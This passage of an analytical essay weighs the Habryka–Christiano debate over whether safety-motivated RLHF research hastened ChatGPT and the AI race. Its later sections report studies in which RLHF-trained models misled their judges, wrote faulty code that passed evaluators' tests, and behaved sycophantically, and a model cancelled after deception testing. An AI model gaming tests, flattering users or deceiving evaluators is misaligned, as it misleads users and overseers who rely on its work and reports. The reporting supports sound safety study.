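Habryka did not accept Schulman as an independent example, because Schulman was also partly motivated by safety. He noted that no laboratory focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF system, apart from Anthropic, whose founders came from OpenAI. He also thought the long gap between GPT-3 and ChatGPT showed that the step was not inevitable. He put the gap at a year and a half, but it was nearly two and a half years, which strengthens his point.

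DeepMind's Sparrow, from September 2022, is a poor counterexample to Habryka's claim, because Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the Sparrow paper, had started OpenAI's work on RLHF for language models before moving to DeepMind.

Habryka also accused RLHF's defenders of contradicting themselves. They had told him their research was valuable because it might not happen otherwise, but now said it was harmless because it would have happened anyway. Christiano replied that he had always expected someone to do the research eventually, and that its value lay in doing it early.

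Those two claims can both be true, depending on the dates. For example, safety researchers might publish a method in 2017 that companies would otherwise have invented in 2022, just as their models became good enough to sell. Safety research then gains five years, and the product arrives no sooner. If companies would not have invented the method until 2024, the product arrives two years early. Christiano's defense requires something like the first case.

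Companies were able to copy RLHF quickly after 2022. Baidu announced a chatbot trained with it in March 2023, and Baichuan published PPO-tuned models five months after its founding. But they had OpenAI's papers to follow and ChatGPT's success to persuade them. The alternatives also depended on earlier RLHF work. The Stanford group derived DPO from the RLHF objective, and Alpaca and Vicuna imitated OpenAI's models. So there is good evidence that RLHF would have spread fast once someone had shown that it worked commercially, but very little evidence about how long that first demonstration would have taken without safety researchers.

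### What later evidence adds

Christiano argued that the public would have discovered how good language models were by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, 15 weeks after ChatGPT, so if he was right, ChatGPT brought the excitement forward by at most that much. For that to bring powerful AI 8 to 16 weeks closer, each week of earlier excitement would have to save between about half a week and slightly more than a week of development. Habryka could answer that the way ChatGPT was launched also mattered, because it started a race that a quieter GPT-4 release might have avoided.

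A race of some kind did follow. By March 2023, Heaven was describing a new gold rush around language models. In 2026 Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* discussed whether having a billion users was a disadvantage. That is far more users than OpenAI's staff had bet on, but the growth came after four years of better models and heavy investment, so it can't all be credited to the 2022 launch, let alone to RLHF.

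The predicted safety benefits are easier to find. Christiano had expected RLHF to produce realistic examples of models misleading their judges, and researchers have since documented several. In the 2024 programming experiments, ordinary RLHF taught a model to write faulty code that passed the evaluators' tests. The work on sycophancy traced this failure in commercial chatbots partly to the preferences used to train them. Both findings required models already trained with RLHF.

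The record is more mixed on his hope that RLHF would lead to better methods. Models that help people or other models judge answers are now common, but companies adopted AI feedback largely because it was cheaper, and Anthropic's interpretability team still reported in December 2026 that alignment training often generalizes poorly. The fear that RLHF would give developers a false sense of security has not always come true either. OpenAI canceled GPT-6.1 Astra after testing for deception that a pleasant conversation could have hidden.

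None of this can be expressed as a number of weeks lost. Someone who thinks, as Christiano does, that the most useful safety research needs advanced models to study will think losing a few weeks in 2023 mattered little, but someone who thinks governments and researchers needed that time to prepare will disagree. Habryka was also as concerned about the number of companies in the race as about its speed.
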